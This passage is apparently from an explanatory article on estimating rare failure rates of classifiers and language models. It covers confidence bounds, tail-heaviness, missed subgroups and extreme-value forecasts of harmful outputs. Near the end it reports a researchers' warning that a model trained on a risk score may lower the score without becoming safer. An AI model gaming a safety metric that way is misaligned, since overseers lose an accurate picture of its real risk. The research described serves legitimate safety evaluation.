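Because the mean and standard deviation are estimates, Günther and Liggesmeyer replace the mean with a lower confidence limit and the standard deviation with an upper one, then recalculate the failure probability. They add the probability that at least one limit is wrong and choose the confidence levels that minimize the total. In simulations with normally distributed scores, the result was below the true failure rate in about six of every million trials. It is still an estimate rather than a guaranteed bound, because one step replaces an unknown average with its observed value.

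They tried the method on a breast-cancer dataset. A simple classifier missed one of 120 malignant tumours in the test half:

| Method | Miss rate for malignant tumours |
|---|---|
| Observed | 0.8% |
| Normal curve fitted to the scores | 1.6% |
| Upper bound from the scores | 6.4% |
| Exact binomial bound, 95% confidence | 3.9% |

Counting gives the lower of the two bounds here, although they are at different confidence levels. For benign tumours, the scores were not normally distributed. The fitted curve gave an error rate of 3.0%, but the classifier had actually misjudged 4.5%. Günther and Liggesmeyer say that their method fails in this case and that nobody yet knows how close to normal the scores have to be.

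### Same scores, different tails

A normality test on 300 scores mainly checks the middle of the distribution, but the miss rate depends on the far tail. The next table compares a normal distribution with a slightly heavier-tailed one (Student's t with 20 degrees of freedom, scaled to the same mean and standard deviation).

| Score at least this far below the mean | Bell curve | Heavier tail | Ratio |
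|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 15.9% | 15.2% | 0.96 |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 2.4% | 1.05 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 0.24% | 1.8 |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.003% | 0.021% | 7 |
| 5 standard deviations | 0.00003% | 0.0019% | 65 |

Under either distribution, engineers would expect about seven of 300 scores to fall more than two standard deviations below the mean and at most one to fall more than three below, so they could not reliably tell the distributions apart. But if the threshold is five standard deviations below the mean, the miss rate is one in 3.5 million under the bell curve and one in 54,000 under the other distribution.

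The slice could also contain a small group with entirely different scores. For example, if one person in 200 uses a wheelchair and the detector always misses wheelchair users, more than a fifth of samples of 300 would include none of them, and both curves would then fit well. Scores can also be missing for the people who matter most for estimating the failure rate, since many detectors discard low-scoring candidates before anyone can record them.

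### Forecasts from the most extreme scores

Extreme value theory shows that, for many distributions, the most extreme values follow one of a few standard patterns, so engineers can fit a curve to only the tail of the scores and extend it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tested this on language models. For each query, they calculated the probability p that the model would give a harmful answer, and converted it to a score, −ln(−ln p). They took the ten highest scores, plotted the logarithm of the share of queries that scored at least as high, and fitted a straight line. Extending the line gave a forecast for much larger numbers of queries. They compared it with a normal curve fitted to all the scores:

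| Forecast of harmful chemical or biological answers | Normal curve | Line through the ten highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Share of queries above a danger level, average error | 2,000- to 11,000-fold | 6- to 7-fold |
| Risk of the worst query, average error | 250-fold | 50-fold |
| Risk of the worst query, how often too low | 72% | 34% |

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. Fitting the tail was clearly better, but it still underestimated the risk a third of the time. They drew the small and large sets from the same source, so they did not test what happens when the mix of queries changes.

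Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the same forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic. Their forecast of the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word was too low for all eleven models. Such errors often occur because the small test set lacks a rare kind of input that appears in use, so the line describes only the common inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no forecasting method can fix this if scores on common inputs carry little information about rare ones.

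They propose retraining the model until the forecast is accurate. On new sets of toxic prompts, this cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. Retraining a detector this way would require many examples of wheelchair users, which the engineers lack. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model trained on a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer.

According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), researchers have used extreme value theory to predict collisions from near misses in ordinary traffic, but here too the results depend heavily on which score they use to measure danger.

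Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026), in *Extreme Binary Classification*, use the theory to set the threshold itself. They want a miss rate well below 1/N with only N examples of the class that must not be missed. At that level, guarantees that require no assumptions about the scores become worthless. For example, 300 encounters without a miss give only 3% confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.01%. Gruffaz and colleagues therefore use the most extreme scores to estimate how much further out future examples could lie, and move the threshold beyond that point.

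On four datasets, including ones on bank fraud and cancer screening, Gruffaz and colleagues' method kept misses low compared with established methods. But each dataset had at most about 500 positive examples, too few to confirm a miss rate below 1/N. The researchers say that their assumptions about the tail are difficult and sometimes impossible to verify, and that their theory should guide the design rather than set a precise target. Engineers could still use the method to choose a more cautious threshold for wheelchair users, accepting more false alarms, and then count the misses on new encounters.
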